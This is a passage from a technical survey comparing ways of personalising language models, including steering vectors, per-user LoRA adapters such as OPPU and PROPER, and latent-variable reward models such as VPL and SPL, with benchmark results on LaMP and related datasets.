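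None of these studies directly tests whether a vector preserves a single fact or an exception to a habit. TAP-PER's stored prefix has enough space to do so: it has more than 500,000 bits, and a yes-or-no fact about each of the reviewer's 200 films would take only 200. But the prefix is trained to predict her responses in general, and one unusual review hardly affects how well it does that. Pooling dilutes such a review further, since each review makes up only 0.5 per cent of a plain average over 200. This would be useful for the five-star review she wrote as a favour to a friend, but it would also obscure the one piece in which she says that she no longer reviews films by a former colleague.

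Steering vectors are also limited because they shift the model's activations in the same way whatever it is writing about. They therefore suit a general habit, such as using short sentences, better than a conditional rule, such as forgiving a slow pace unless it comes from padding. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a single vector may blend word choice, sentence structure and the organisation of a text.

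### When the base model changes

A text profile can go straight into a new model's prompt, but a stored soft prompt or steering vector is specific to the model it was made for. The old vectors won't fit a new model whose hidden states have a different width. Even if the widths match, the vectors will probably mean something else, because each model's training arranges its internal directions differently.

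None of these papers tests moving one person's vectors to another model. Persona-Plug and TAP-PER both worked with a second language model, but only after their developers retrained the components. The closest evidence comes from User-LLM, where Ning and colleagues froze both the encoder and the language model and trained only the layers that connect them. The system's first guess for the next film was then correct 2.3 per cent of the time, compared with 5.5 per cent when everything was trained together and 5.0 per cent when only the language model was frozen. So the encoder had to adapt to the language model, and a simple conversion between them was not enough. But this encoder had never worked with any language model, and vectors made for a similar model might convert more easily.

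How much work it takes to switch language models depends on the design. Persona-Plug's frozen text encoder is separate from the language model, so its vectors for past items remain valid and only the shared parts need retraining. A steering vector requires running every past text through the new model and choosing the layer and strength again. TAP-PER has to retrain its shared parts, recompute its record vectors and train a new stored prefix for each user. On headlines, updating the prefix of a user with 200 records took about 19 seconds on one A800 processor, so a million users would take roughly 5,400 hours of processor time. All three designs need the original histories to adapt to a new model, so an operator who had deleted them to protect users' privacy would have to start again from new data.

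## What does a per-user adapter learn?

Unlike a steering vector, a per-user adapter changes the weights that compute the hidden states, so its effect can vary with the input. It could therefore, in principle, represent a conditional rule such as the film reviewer's rule about padding.

### Counting the numbers

A weight matrix turns a vector of d numbers into a vector of k numbers. LoRA leaves the original matrix W₀ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

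W = W₀ + AB

A has d rows and r columns, and B has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is small. A reduces the input to r numbers. B uses those numbers to weight r fixed directions, and the model adds their weighted sum to the output of W₀. At rank 8, the adapter can respond to only eight features of the input at each matrix, and training determines which eight.

If d and k are both 4,096, a common size, the full matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers. The two thin matrices together have 4,096 × 8 + 8 × 4,096 = 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many.

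Salemi and Zamani (2024), in *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, attached rank-8 adapters to the 216 query, key and value matrices in the attention layers of the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5-XXL. One person's adapter has about 14 million parameters and takes up 55 megabytes, compared with 45 gigabytes for a copy of the whole model. A million users would need 55 terabytes of adapters or 45,000 terabytes of full copies.

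That is still nearly 800 times the size of the reviewer's 200 reviews as plain text, and more than a thousand numbers for every word she wrote. An adapter is therefore unlikely to be limited by lack of space. When Salemi and Zamani raised the rank from 8 to 64, the error on star ratings fell only from 0.308 to 0.301, and film-tag accuracy stayed at about 0.36.

### One adapter per person

The best-known method is One PEFT Per User, or OPPU. PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA. Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, describe the procedure, which they ran on LaMP with Llama-2-7B:

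1. Set aside the 100 people with the longest histories as test users. Train the model on everyone else's examples of the task, and merge the result into its weights.
2. Freeze the model.
3. Attach a new LoRA adapter for one test user. For each past pair (x, y), show the model x and adjust the adapter so that the person's own response y becomes more probable.
4. Load that adapter whenever the person makes a request.

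Training on other people's data first is meant to keep the personal adapter from learning the task itself. If the model has already learned how film reviews are usually written, the adapter mainly has to learn how the reviewer's 200 pieces differ.

Some histories don't contain pairs of task inputs and outputs. In the tweet task, the history has the person's tweets but no paraphrases of them, and in the citation task it has a researcher's papers but none of the choices between two candidates. In these cases, OPPU trains the adapter to predict each next token of the person's texts. This can teach it the person's subjects and wording, but gives it no practice at the task. Salemi and Zamani instead create pairs, for example by giving the model the first 10 to 20 per cent of a tweet and having it write the rest.

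Pairs of film descriptions and tags seem to matter a lot when training an adapter to predict a person's film tags. OPPU's accuracy was 0.600 when the adapter trained on both together, compared with 0.499 for the person's tags alone, 0.486 for film descriptions alone and 0.478 for the non-personalised baseline. For prompts, by contrast, Wu and colleagues found that a list of past tags worked better than complete pairs. A possible reason is that a model can get tag frequencies from a list in its prompt, whereas learning to predict the next tag in a list is poor training for tagging a film from its description.

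An adapter trained on pairs of inputs and responses can learn how often a person gives each response. Tan, Zeng and colleagues describe a user who often tagged films "based on a book". For a new film, retrieval returned mostly unrelated films and the model chose the wrong tag, while the model with the adapter chose the right one.

### When the history doesn't resemble the request

Retrieval needs a past item that is relevant to the request. To see what happens without one, Tan, Zeng and colleagues ranked each person's history by similarity to the test question and kept only the 100 least similar items. They call this a user behaviour shift.

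| Task (metric) | History | No personalisation | One retrieved item | Adapter | Adapter and one item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation (accuracy) | Full | 0.659 | 0.659 | 0.683 | 0.675 |
| | 100 least similar | 0.659 | 0.626 | 0.683 | 0.699 |
| Scholarly title (ROUGE-1) | Full | 0.476 | 0.505 | 0.519 | 0.522 |
| | 100 least similar | 0.476 | 0.475 | 0.493 | 0.490 |

On titles, retrieval lost its entire gain over the non-personalised baseline, while the adapter kept about 40 per cent of its gain. On citations, the adapter kept all of its gain, but the test had only 123 questions, and the adapter answered just three more correctly than the baseline (84 against 81, or 0.683 against 0.659). On tweets, however, retrieval scored higher than the adapter even when it used the least similar items (0.543 against 0.528).

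The test also reduces the amount of history. People in the title task had 443 papers on average, so the adapter lost more than three quarters of its training data, including the most relevant part. Its lower score could come from having less data or from losing the most relevant data.

The test measures whether habits learned on some subjects carry over to others, such as when a reviewer of documentaries is sent a thriller. No user's behaviour changed, so the test doesn't show how an adapter handles such a change. If the reviewer had started giving higher ratings since last year, an adapter trained on her old reviews would presumably still predict the lower ones.

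### How much of it is personal?

Tan, Zeng and colleagues compared the adapters of 100 users and found cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The adapters may therefore contain much that is common to all users, as well as individual quirks, even after the model has been trained on the task. But LoRA training usually starts matrix A at random values and matrix B at zero, so part of the similarity could be left over from initialization if every adapter started from the same random values.

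*LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) provides a more direct check by comparing personal adapters with one adapter shared by all users. Gemma 3 with one billion parameters had a ROUGE-1 score of 0.231 without an adapter. A shared adapter of rank 4 raised the score to 0.331, and training a separate adapter for each user instead raised it to 0.333. The shared adapter therefore achieved nearly all of the gain without being fitted to any individual. All the personal adapters were trained with the same learning rate, which may have lowered the scores of some, but the result shows why a personal adapter should be compared with a shared one and not just with the model without an adapter.

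### Assembling an adapter from other people's

Training an adapter for each person also takes time and storage. In *Personalized Pieces*, Tan, Liu and Jiang (2024) report that OPPU needs about 20 minutes on one RTX A6000 GPU and 17 megabytes of storage per user for the rating task. Their alternative, Per-Pcs, trains full adapters for only 50 people, who agree to share them. To choose these people, it clusters candidates by their histories and takes the most active person from each cluster.

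Per-Pcs then cuts each shared adapter into pieces, one pair of thin matrices per layer. Each piece gets a gate, a vector trained to match the hidden states for which the piece is useful. To assemble an adapter for the reviewer, the system runs her reviews through the model. At each layer, it compares the resulting hidden states with the gates, picks the few pieces that match best, and adds them together, weighted by how closely they match. It needs no training on her reviews, and stores only which pieces it picked and their weights.

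Per-Pcs used about a seventh of OPPU's computing time and one thirty-eighth of its storage. In a test on 100 randomly chosen users, its accuracy on film tags was 0.410, compared with 0.463 for OPPU and 0.340 for the non-personalised baseline. It matched OPPU on ratings, with an error of 0.262, and on headlines, with a ROUGE-1 score of 0.193.

Only the way the pieces are combined is specific to the user, because every number in the matrices comes from the sharers' histories. If none of the 50 sharers treats padding as the reviewer does, a weighted sum of their pieces probably won't either. The ties with OPPU may mean that a mixture of 50 people is enough to reproduce the habits that raise scores on these metrics, or that OPPU's own adapters learned little on those tasks that was specific to one person.

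### Population, group and person

*PROPER* (Zhang, Wu et al., 2025) keeps a personal adapter but leaves less for it to learn. It first trains one adapter on the whole population and freezes it. Next it trains several group adapters and a router that sets how much weight each one gets. The router uses the text and a learned vector for the user, and a penalty discourages it from giving different users the same mixture. Finally, PROPER freezes the group adapters and trains a personal adapter on one user's history, with a new router that uses the personal adapter's output to choose among the groups.

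Each stage can therefore correct only what the earlier ones got wrong. The table shows Llama-2-7B's scores as Zhang, Wu and colleagues added each stage.

| Task (metric) | Population | Groups added | Personal adapter added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation (accuracy) | 0.674 | 0.663 | 0.691 |
| Film tag (accuracy) | 0.593 | 0.701 | 0.747 |
| Product rating (MAE, lower is better) | 0.250 | 0.196 | 0.178 |
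| News headline (ROUGE-1) | 0.193 | 0.197 | 0.214 |
| Scholarly title (ROUGE-1) | 0.491 | 0.490 | 0.488 |
| Tweet (ROUGE-1) | 0.528 | 0.533 | 0.543 |

Only the personal adapter and the mixture of groups chosen with it are specific to the user. On film tags, the groups account for 10.8 points of the improvement and the last stage for 4.6. Without the new router, the last stage would have added only 2.5 points. On headlines, most of the improvement came from the last stage, which makes sense if headline style varies more between journalists than between groups. ROUGE-1 on scholarly titles fell slightly at each stage, although Zhang, Wu and colleagues describe the gains as consistent across stages.

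PROPER is meant to help people with little data. On the 100 least active users, it had a rating error of 0.303 and a title score of 0.522, compared with OPPU's 0.327 and 0.472. It takes as much storage as OPPU, about 5.5 million numbers per person, and training for 100 users took 180 minutes compared with OPPU's 146.

### Writing an adapter from a profile

Profile-to-PEFT, the method in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, replaces training for each person with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. A language model first summarises the user's history, and the system adds two past items relevant to the request. A frozen embedding model turns this text into one vector. The hypernetwork takes the vector and codes for a layer and a type of matrix, and outputs the adapter matrices A and B for that type of matrix in that layer.

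The hypernetwork is trained to generate an adapter from the earlier part of a person's history so that the adapted model can predict the later part. The variety of people in the training data mattered more than their number. For users unlike those in training, the classification F1 score rose from about 0.508 to 0.560 when the training users came from 50 clusters instead of 10, but adding more users barely improved it.

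Once trained, the hypernetwork took 0.57 seconds per user, compared with 20.44 seconds for OPPU in the same tests. Training it took about seven and a half hours, and the paper estimates that the time saved would make up for this after 1,450 users.

The result is specific to the user only to the extent that it depends on their profile. On classification tasks with unusual users, accuracy was 0.581 with the right profile and 0.532 with no personalisation. Shuffling the profiles reduced it to 0.535, which the paper takes as evidence that the hypernetwork uses the profile's content. But accuracy was still 0.570 in another control, labelled "random user profile". If that means a profile belonging to somebody else, as the label suggests, most of the gain did not depend on who the user was. The same goes for star ratings, where the error was 0.465 without personalisation, 0.276 with a random profile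 and 0.258 with the right one. The writing tasks seem to depend more on the individual user, since about two thirds of the ROUGE-1 gain disappeared with a random profile.

OPPU predicted ratings with a lower error than Profile-to-PEFT, at 0.198 versus 0.258 for unusual users and 0.281 versus 0.383 for randomly selected users. This may be because Profile-to-PEFT's hypernetwork receives the user's history only as a short text. BLUE's profiles showed that a summary can leave out how strictly a person rates, and the hypernetwork can't recover that information.

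### An adapter from ten examples

OPPU's main tests used very active users. In *PRISP*, Park, Kim and Moon (2026) gave each method only a user's ten latest items and one pass through them, using the small model Qwen3-0.6B. The other methods could also train on 50 examples of the task from other users.

PRISP uses no data from other users for the task. An existing hypernetwork writes a starting adapter from a description of the task, such as choosing a tag for a film. PRISP then places a small square matrix C between the two thin ones:

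W = W₀ + ACB

C starts as the identity matrix, so it initially changes nothing. At rank 8, it has only 64 numbers per weight matrix. The system trains B and C on the ten items but freezes A, so the task description determines which input features the adapter responds to, and the person's data can only change what the adapter does with them.

With a retrieved item and a text profile in the prompt, film-tag accuracy was 0.369. Adding an OPPU adapter raised it only to 0.373, so OPPU gained almost nothing from ten examples. PRISP reached 0.428, and its rating error was 0.339, compared with 0.410 for OPPU. However, PRISP scored below the non-personalised baseline on titles (0.417 against 0.435) and tweets (0.420 against 0.441).

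The film-tag result also overstates how much PRISP learned about the person. The non-personalised baseline got 8.4 per cent of the tags right, close to the 6.7 per cent expected from guessing among 15 tags. Much of the rise must therefore come from learning how to do the task, which PRISP has to do from the task description and the same ten items.

### Overfitting and forgetting

If three of the reviewer's first four pieces mention the weather, an adapter that overfits them might make the model mention the weather in everything it writes. Salemi and Zamani trained each adapter for 50 passes over one person's data, which averaged about 16 tweets for the tweet histories. They found that adapters helped more when people had longer histories. Overfitting can also mean memorising passages word for word, although *Evaluating Memorization in Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* found a lower risk of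 this with parameter-efficient methods than with standard fine-tuning.

A per-user adapter can make a model worse. In the Profile-to-PEFT tests with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, OPPU's adapters lowered ROUGE-1 from 0.376 to 0.353 on tweets and from 0.283 to 0.208 on Reddit posts. The adapters may have overfitted, or training on a person's raw tweets may have weakened the model's ability to follow an instruction to paraphrase (forgetting). Testing the same adapters on unrelated tasks would help to distinguish these explanations.

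This kind of forgetting is at least reversible, because W₀ stays frozen and removing the adapter restores the original model. Tan, Zeng and colleagues cite earlier work on how well such methods resist forgetting, but do not test this themselves. The nearest evidence comes from Park and colleagues, who tested methods that combine other users' adapters. With adapters from the wrong task, these methods performed only about 50 to 60 per cent as well as with adapters from the right task. Whatever those adapters had learned about people was closely tied to one kind of request, so an adapter trained on the reviewer's film reviews may be of little use for her emails.

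The adapter itself might also forget habits that appear only in the reviewer's old pieces if a system kept training it on the newest ones. None of these studies updates an adapter repeatedly as a person changes. PROPER assumes that preferences are fixed, and OPPU trains on the whole history at once, including any parts that contradict each other.

### Retraining for a new base model

Like a soft prompt or a steering vector, an adapter is specific to one model, because AB is a correction to that model's W₀. If the adapter is moved to a new model whose matrices have the same shape, it will correct errors that the new model may not make. None of these papers measures how much of the adapter's benefit would remain, though more may remain when the new model is a light update of the old one.

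The safe course is to retrain the adapters. Training a million OPPU adapters would take about 5,700 hours of processor time at 20.44 seconds per person, or more than 300,000 hours at the 20 minutes that Tan, Liu and Jiang report for long rating histories. Per-Pcs would need new adapters and gates for its 50 sharers, and would then have to reassemble everyone else's adapter. PRISP would need a hypernetwork for the new model before it could retrain anyone's adapter.

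Profile-to-PEFT would also need a new hypernetwork, but could then generate a million adapters in about 160 hours. It is the only one of these methods that could work without the original histories, if the operator had kept the text summaries. Using the summary alone, instead of the summary plus retrieved items, lowered its accuracy on classification tasks from 0.581 to 0.562 and raised its rating error from 0.258 to 0.304.

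## How does a latent-variable reward model infer what one person prefers?

A latent-variable reward model uses a shared encoder to estimate a hidden variable z from a few of a person's choices between answers. It can then use z to score any new answer for that person. Unlike most per-user adapters, it needs no training on a new person.

### Two people, two answers

In the earlier example, a majority outvoted the film reviewer. Suppose instead that she and a more effusive critic contribute equal numbers of comparisons. She picks the dry draft with probability 0.73, and he picks the gushing one with the same probability. Each kind of draft then wins half of the pooled comparisons, so a single reward model fits the data best by giving both the same score. That score matches neither critic's preference, and more data from them wouldn't change it.

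A model's log-loss is higher when it isn't told who is choosing. Log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice, so a prediction of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 per choice. A model that is told who is choosing would average 0.58, which is 0.11 lower. The remaining loss comes from randomness in each person's own choices.

Poddar and colleagues simulated a maze in which users wanted a robot to go to different places. A robot trained on averaged rewards went somewhere none of them wanted. The researchers also tested models that predict how much scores vary across the population. Such a model can predict that people will disagree about the two drafts, but not which one the reviewer prefers.

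### From comparisons to a distribution over z

In Variational Preference Learning (VPL), the method of Poddar and colleagues, a frozen language model turns each prompt and response into a vector. A small network combines the vectors for the chosen and rejected responses, and an attention layer pools the person's comparisons. The output is a mean μ and a variance σ² for each number in z, which together define a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. A distribution is more suitable than a single estimate because three choices may fit several kinds of person.

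The reward network takes a prompt x, a response y and a value of z drawn from this distribution, and returns a score r(x, y, z). The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that the person chooses one over the other.

The training data contain choices but no values of z. To get the probability of a choice c without knowing z, one would have to average over all possible values:

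p(c) = ∫ p(c | z) p(z) dz

Here p(z) is the prior, the distribution assumed for a person whose choices are unknown, usually a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The integral is too expensive to compute, so VPL maximises a lower bound on it. Let D be the person's comparisons and q(z | D) the encoder's distribution. Multiplying and dividing by q gives

log p(c) = log E_q[p(c | z) p(z) / q(z | D)]

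where E_q is the average over values of z drawn from q. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so

log p(c) ≥ E_q[log p(c | z)] − KL(q(z | D) ‖ p(z))

The first term on the right is high when the encoder's z helps the reward network predict the person's choices. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior. For one number in z, with a standard Gaussian prior, it equals

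½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

This is zero when μ = 0 and σ² = 1, the values the encoder would output if it had no information about the person. With μ = 1 and σ² = 0.25, it is 0.82. The penalty therefore makes it less likely that a few accidental choices will produce a confident estimate of what someone prefers.

In practice, a weight β multiplies the penalty. Poddar and colleagues set β to 0.0001 on the simpler of their two language datasets and to zero on the harder one, so their main language results come from a model trained without the penalty.

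### Putting people's scores on one scale

Choices give information only about differences between scores, and they may not determine how large those differences are. If the reviewer always picked the dry draft, a wider gap between the scores would always make her choices more probable. One person's scores can therefore end up much larger than another's, and a system trained to maximise the raw scores would give more weight to the preferences of the person with the larger scores.

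As a remedy, Poddar and colleagues replace each score with the average probability that the response would beat others from a sample:

r̃(A, z) = average over B of P(A chosen over B | z)

Suppose three drafts score 40, 20 and 0 for one person and 4, 2 and 0 for another. The gap between the best and worst drafts is ten times larger for the first person. After the conversion, the gaps are 1.00 and 0.86. In the simulated maze, the conversion worked better than the other rescaling methods tested.

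### Using the variance to choose questions

A large variance means the encoder is still uncertain about the person, so a system can use the variance to decide what to ask next. If two drafts are equally dry, the reviewer's choice between them reveals little about whether she likes dry writing. VPL samples sets of candidate questions, runs the encoder on every possible pattern of answers (4 patterns for two questions, 256 for eight), and selects the set expected to reduce uncertainty about z the most. The search needs to run only once after training, because every new user can answer the same questions.

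In simulated robot tasks, questions selected this way performed as well as about twice as many random questions. Poddar and colleagues did not test this with language models. The variance may also be unreliable in a model trained with β = 0, which removes the penalty. Random variation in z makes choices harder to predict, so training without the penalty favors a smaller variance even when the person's preferences are unclear.

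### The first language tests

Both language datasets used simulated people. In the Pets dataset, two types of user agree that birds are the best pets and rabbits the worst, but disagree about cats and dogs. On the disputed pairs, VPL predicted every choice correctly, while a single reward model was right 63 per cent of the time.

The harder dataset, UltraFeedback-P, contains varied prompts with responses already scored on several qualities. Each type of user chooses by one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. In the version with two types, Poddar and colleagues kept only pairs on which the types disagreed. With eight comparisons per person, VPL reached 75 per cent accuracy with GPT-2, compared with 50 per cent for a single reward model, and 76 per cent with Llama-2-7B, compared with 47 per cent. In a version with four types and two to eight comparisons per person, VPL reached 61 per cent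 with GPT-2, compared with 53 per cent for the single model.

VPL still did better than the single model when a quarter of each person's answers were reversed. When half were reversed, so that the answers carried no information, the two models did about the same. VPL also matched the single model when all users had the same preference (77.2 compared with 77.0 per cent).

These tests are much easier than modelling real individuals. With only two types of user, z needs just one bit to record which type someone is, although it had 512 or 1,024 numbers. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that realistic datasets with diverse users did not yet exist at scale. In their language tests, they measured only how well VPL predicted choices and did not use its scores to train a model to write better answers.

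### When the reward model ignores z

VPL can fail by reverting to a single reward model for everyone. *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports that the encoder sometimes produced nearly the same distribution for every user, close to the prior. Replacing z with random noise then made almost no difference to the predictions. This failure, called posterior collapse, was already known from other models that infer hidden variables.

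A heavy KL penalty can make collapse the best solution. In the example above, knowing who is choosing lowers the prediction loss by 0.11 per choice, but a z that reliably distinguishes two equally common people has an average KL divergence of at least 0.69. With β = 1 and one choice to predict, ignoring z would therefore give a lower total loss.

But that can't fully explain Kim and Kim's results, because their values of β were between 0.0000003 and 0.00003. On UltraFeedback-P with two types, VPL collapsed at the smallest value but not at one ten times larger. With four types, it collapsed at all three values they tried, with both Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B.

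Kim and Kim suggest that noisy choices between complex texts are hard to compress, so z is unreliable during training. The reward network can also predict many choices from the responses alone. Once it has learned to predict choices without z, a better z no longer improves its predictions. Even a tiny penalty can then push the encoder towards the prior.

Their remedy, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), invents an opposite for each person by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in every pair. When VPL had learned to distinguish people, this reversed the sign of the mean μ and left the variance almost unchanged. When VPL had collapsed, neither changed. SPL therefore adds a guidance loss to the training objective:

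½(1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + η · ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap))

Here ℓ is the logarithm of the variance, η is a weight (0.1 in most tests), and cos is the cosine similarity, which is −1 for vectors pointing in opposite directions. The loss is zero when the means point in opposite directions and the log-variances point in the same direction.

SPL also reshapes the Gaussian into a more flexible distribution. The encoder produces an extra vector c, which SPL splits into a part that changes sign under the swap, ½(c − c_swap), and a part that stays the same, ½(c + c_swap). If c = (3, 1) and c_swap = (−1, 1), these parts are (2, 0) and (1, 1). SPL uses the first part to shift z and the second to stretch or shrink it. z then rescales and shifts the numbers that represent each response, so that z's influence on the score can vary.

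In the table, "active" is the percentage of numbers in z whose mean varies noticeably between people. All results use β = 0.000003 and up to eight comparisons per person.

| Model | Types of user | Single reward model, % correct | VPL, % correct | VPL, % active | SPL, % correct | SPL, % active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | 62.3 | 62.4 | 88 | 63.3 | 93 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4 | 57.1 | 57.0 | 0 | 61.6 | 82 |
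| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 62.6 | 62.7 | 91 | 63.7 | 97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 57.4 | 57.1 | 0 | 62.2 | 96 |

SPL avoided collapse at every value of β tested, and increased processor time by less than 2 per cent compared with VPL. It helped most with four types of user, where VPL had collapsed. With two types of user, VPL predicted choices no better than the single reward model, even though about 90 per cent of z was active. Variation in z therefore doesn't prove that z contains anything useful about a person's preferences.

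The VPL results here are far below the 75 to 76 per cent that Poddar and colleagues reported with two types. A single reward model should get only half the choices right if two equally common types disagree on every pair, but here it got 62 per cent right. Kim and Kim's version of the data probably includes many pairs on which the types agree, so the two sets of results aren't comparable.

With the 3B model and four types, removing the guidance loss lowered SPL's accuracy from 61.6 to 58.5 per cent. The number of comparisons mattered just as much. SPL lost most of its advantage over the single model for people close to a cold start, scoring 58.1 per cent against 56.9 when each person had only two to four comparisons.

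### A person as weights on shared reward functions

A simpler design learns a few reward functions from everyone's choices and represents each person by how much weight she gives to each. If R₁ to R_K are the shared functions, her score is

r(x, y) = w₁R₁(x, y) + w₂R₂(x, y) + … + w_K R_K(x, y)

Researchers call this low-rank reward modelling. A table of every person's score for every response would be the product of two thin matrices, one of people's weights and one of shared scores, much like the matrix product in LoRA. LoRe, a 2025 method by Bose and colleagues that Kim and Kim cite, is one example.

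Suppose R₁ measures restraint and R₂ measures warmth. The dry draft scores 3 for restraint and 0 for warmth, and the gushing draft scores 0 and 2. If the reviewer's weight on restraint is w and her weight on warmth is 1 − w, the dry draft's lead is

3w − 2(1 − w) = 5w − 2

If she picks the dry draft, w is probably above 0.4. A second pair might contain a draft that is 1 point more restrained than the other but 4 points less warm, so its lead is w − 4(1 − w) = 5w − 4. If she picks the warmer draft from this pair, w is probably below 0.8. Her two choices are most probable at w = 0.6, which gives the dry draft in the first pair a lead of 1 and a 0.73 probability of being picked.

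Finding the weights is a small calculation because the shared functions stay fixed. However, no choice of weights can represent a preference that those functions don't capture, such as the reviewer's rule if none of them distinguishes justified slowness from padding. VPL's reward network can combine z with features of a response in more complicated ways, but it also has to learn those combinations from other people's choices.

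*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method called PAL. PAL learns K prototype preferences, each a vector pₖ, and represents a person by a weighted average of them, a = Σ wₖpₖ, where the weights are non-negative and sum to one. The score of a response with vector f is the dot product f · a, which equals Σ wₖ(f · pₖ). The score is therefore also a weighted sum of shared reward functions, f · pₖ.

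### Describing the preferences in words

A few choices can be explained in many ways. If the reviewer picked a draft that was both drier and shorter, she may have liked its tone, its length or something it said about the film. Ryan and colleagues' own method, SynthesizeMe, has a language model propose explanations in words and test them against the person's other choices:

1. The model sees a prompt and two responses, explains which one the person might prefer, and makes a prediction. SynthesizeMe discards the explanation if the prediction is wrong. It repeats this with up to ten random subsets of the choices, and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts choices it has held back.
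2. The model turns the surviving explanations into a short persona, which is a text profile of the person's preferences.
3. With the persona in the prompt, SynthesizeMe looks for the past comparisons that are most useful as examples.

A language model acting as judge then receives the persona and examples and predicts new choices. Ryan and colleagues tested this on real choices made by 131 Chatbot Arena users and 723 users from PRISM, a study with participants around the world. The Chatbot Arena users had a median of 7 comparisons each. The PRISM users had a median of 22, though these came from a median of only five conversations per person.

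The table gives the percentage of choices predicted correctly, and guessing would get about 50 per cent right. The 8B model's two rows for a judge with a persona use a persona-writing instruction that Ryan and colleagues optimised with the 70B model.

| Method | Arena, 8B | PRISM, 8B | Arena, 70B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without user information | 53.7 | 52.8 | 56.7 | 54.4 |
| Judge with persona | 59.2 | 55.0 | 53.7 | 53.8 |
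| Judge with past comparisons | 55.1 | 54.9 | 62.0 | 57.8 |
| Judge with both | 61.6 | 55.2 | 62.0 | 57.0 |
| VPL | 54.9 | 58.2 | – | – |
| PAL | 56.7 | 54.2 | – | – |
| Single trained reward model | 68.3 | 64.3 | 71.5 | 63.5 |
| Single trained reward model with persona | 67.3 | 63.1 | 72.2 | 64.0 |

The results don't clearly favour text or latent vectors. The 8B judge with a persona and examples did better than VPL on Arena, but the uncertainty is about 4 points for the judge and 6 for VPL. On PRISM, VPL did better by 3 points, with an uncertainty of less than 2 points for each. Unlike the judge, VPL had also trained on other people's choices.

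With the 70B judge, the persona alone did no better than no user information, so the benefit came from the person's past comparisons. Similarly, BLUE's profiles worked best alongside a user's latest items. On Arena, accuracy with the 70B judge rose by almost 0.8 points for each additional comparison, up to the limit of 15.

A single reward model trained on everybody's choices beat every personalised method that didn't build on it. Some of this advantage may come from training on the full collections, which included users with too few choices for personalisation. Ryan and colleagues also removed test pairs on which five model judges largely agreed, which made the test especially hard for model judges. The fairest comparison is between the last two rows of the table, where adding a persona raised or lowered accuracy by about a point or less, well within the uncertainty. The study therefore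 provides no good evidence that a persona improves a well-trained reward model for these users.

The personas may not have been specific enough. PRISM participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a language model. GPT-4o-mini judged that the 70B model's personas matched the right person's statement 56 per cent of the time and a random person's about 46 per cent.

Like other text profiles, the personas can move between models. Personas and examples produced by Llama-3.2-3B helped GPT-4o-mini predict choices.

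PLUS (Preference Learning Using Summarization; Nam et al., 2025) takes a related approach. It uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the summaries, while simultaneously training the reward model that receives them. This applies the prediction rewards used for text profiles to choices between answers. Kim and Kim cite PLUS as evidence that compressing choices between texts into a single z is very difficult.

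### When a profile makes a reward model worse

Giving a reward model more information about the user can lower its accuracy. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models using LaMP-QA's 2,830 questions and hidden descriptions of what each asker wanted. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered what the asker wanted and another that avoided it, and a reward model was correct if it scored the first higher.

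Without any user information, the best model was right 72 to 76 per cent of the time, depending on the subject. Ma and colleagues explain that many personal wishes overlap with what most people would want. The rejected answers also seem somewhat worse in general, although the paper describes the pairs as differing only in personal fit. Human annotators rated the preferred answers 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.3 to 4.6. Gemini was right at least 97.8 per cent of the time when it received the hidden wishes, so the personal information could have helped a great deal.

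Adding ten retrieved items from the user's history to the prompt lowered the accuracy of existing reward models. These models had been trained to score an answer to a prompt, but not to infer what a user currently wants from old questions. Ma and colleagues trained a separate planning model to turn the history into a list of what the user likely wants. With this list instead of the raw history, the reward models regained the lost accuracy and often did better than with no user information.

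Training reward models with a user profile had mixed results. Ma and colleagues trained five kinds of reward model on Chatbot Arena data, using written summaries of users' past questions as profiles, and tested each on three subjects. With Llama-3.1-8B, the profile improved 12 of the 15 results. VPL's accuracy on arts questions, for example, rose from 58.3 to 62.7 per cent. With Llama-3.2-3B, only 5 of the 15 improved, and a standard Bradley-Terry model fell from 71.2 to 68.6 per cent on lifestyle questions. According to their implementation notes, the standard model already received some user context in the version labelled as having no profile, so comparing its two versions shows only the effect of adding the summary.

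The benchmark has only one question per user, so Ma and colleagues put the profile into VPL's prompt instead of giving its encoder past comparisons. Their experiment therefore didn't test how well VPL infers preferences from choices.

They also checked whether accuracy on the benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is. Six reward models each picked the best of 16 answers from a small language model, and a judge scored how well the picks matched the asker's wishes. The rank correlation between these scores and benchmark accuracy was 0.26. It was 0.37 when the reward models were used to train the language model instead. Both correlations were higher than those for Ryan and colleagues' benchmark, but with six models they could easily have arisen by chance. The reward model with the lowest accuracy, a 1.8-billion-parameter version of InternLM2, came second in both tests.

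## Which format does best on LaMP?

Three comparisons on LaMP each had a different winner. Salemi and Zamani found that retrieved history helped far more than per-user adapters. Tan, Zeng and colleagues, who developed the adapter method OPPU, got their best results by combining adapters with retrieved history or text profiles. In *Beyond Retrieval*, TAP-PER's learned prefixes scored best on nearly every measure. LaMP can't test latent-variable reward models, because its tasks require a system to choose or write an answer and these models only score answers.

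| | Salemi and Zamani | Tan, Zeng and colleagues | *Beyond Retrieval* |
|---|---|---|---|
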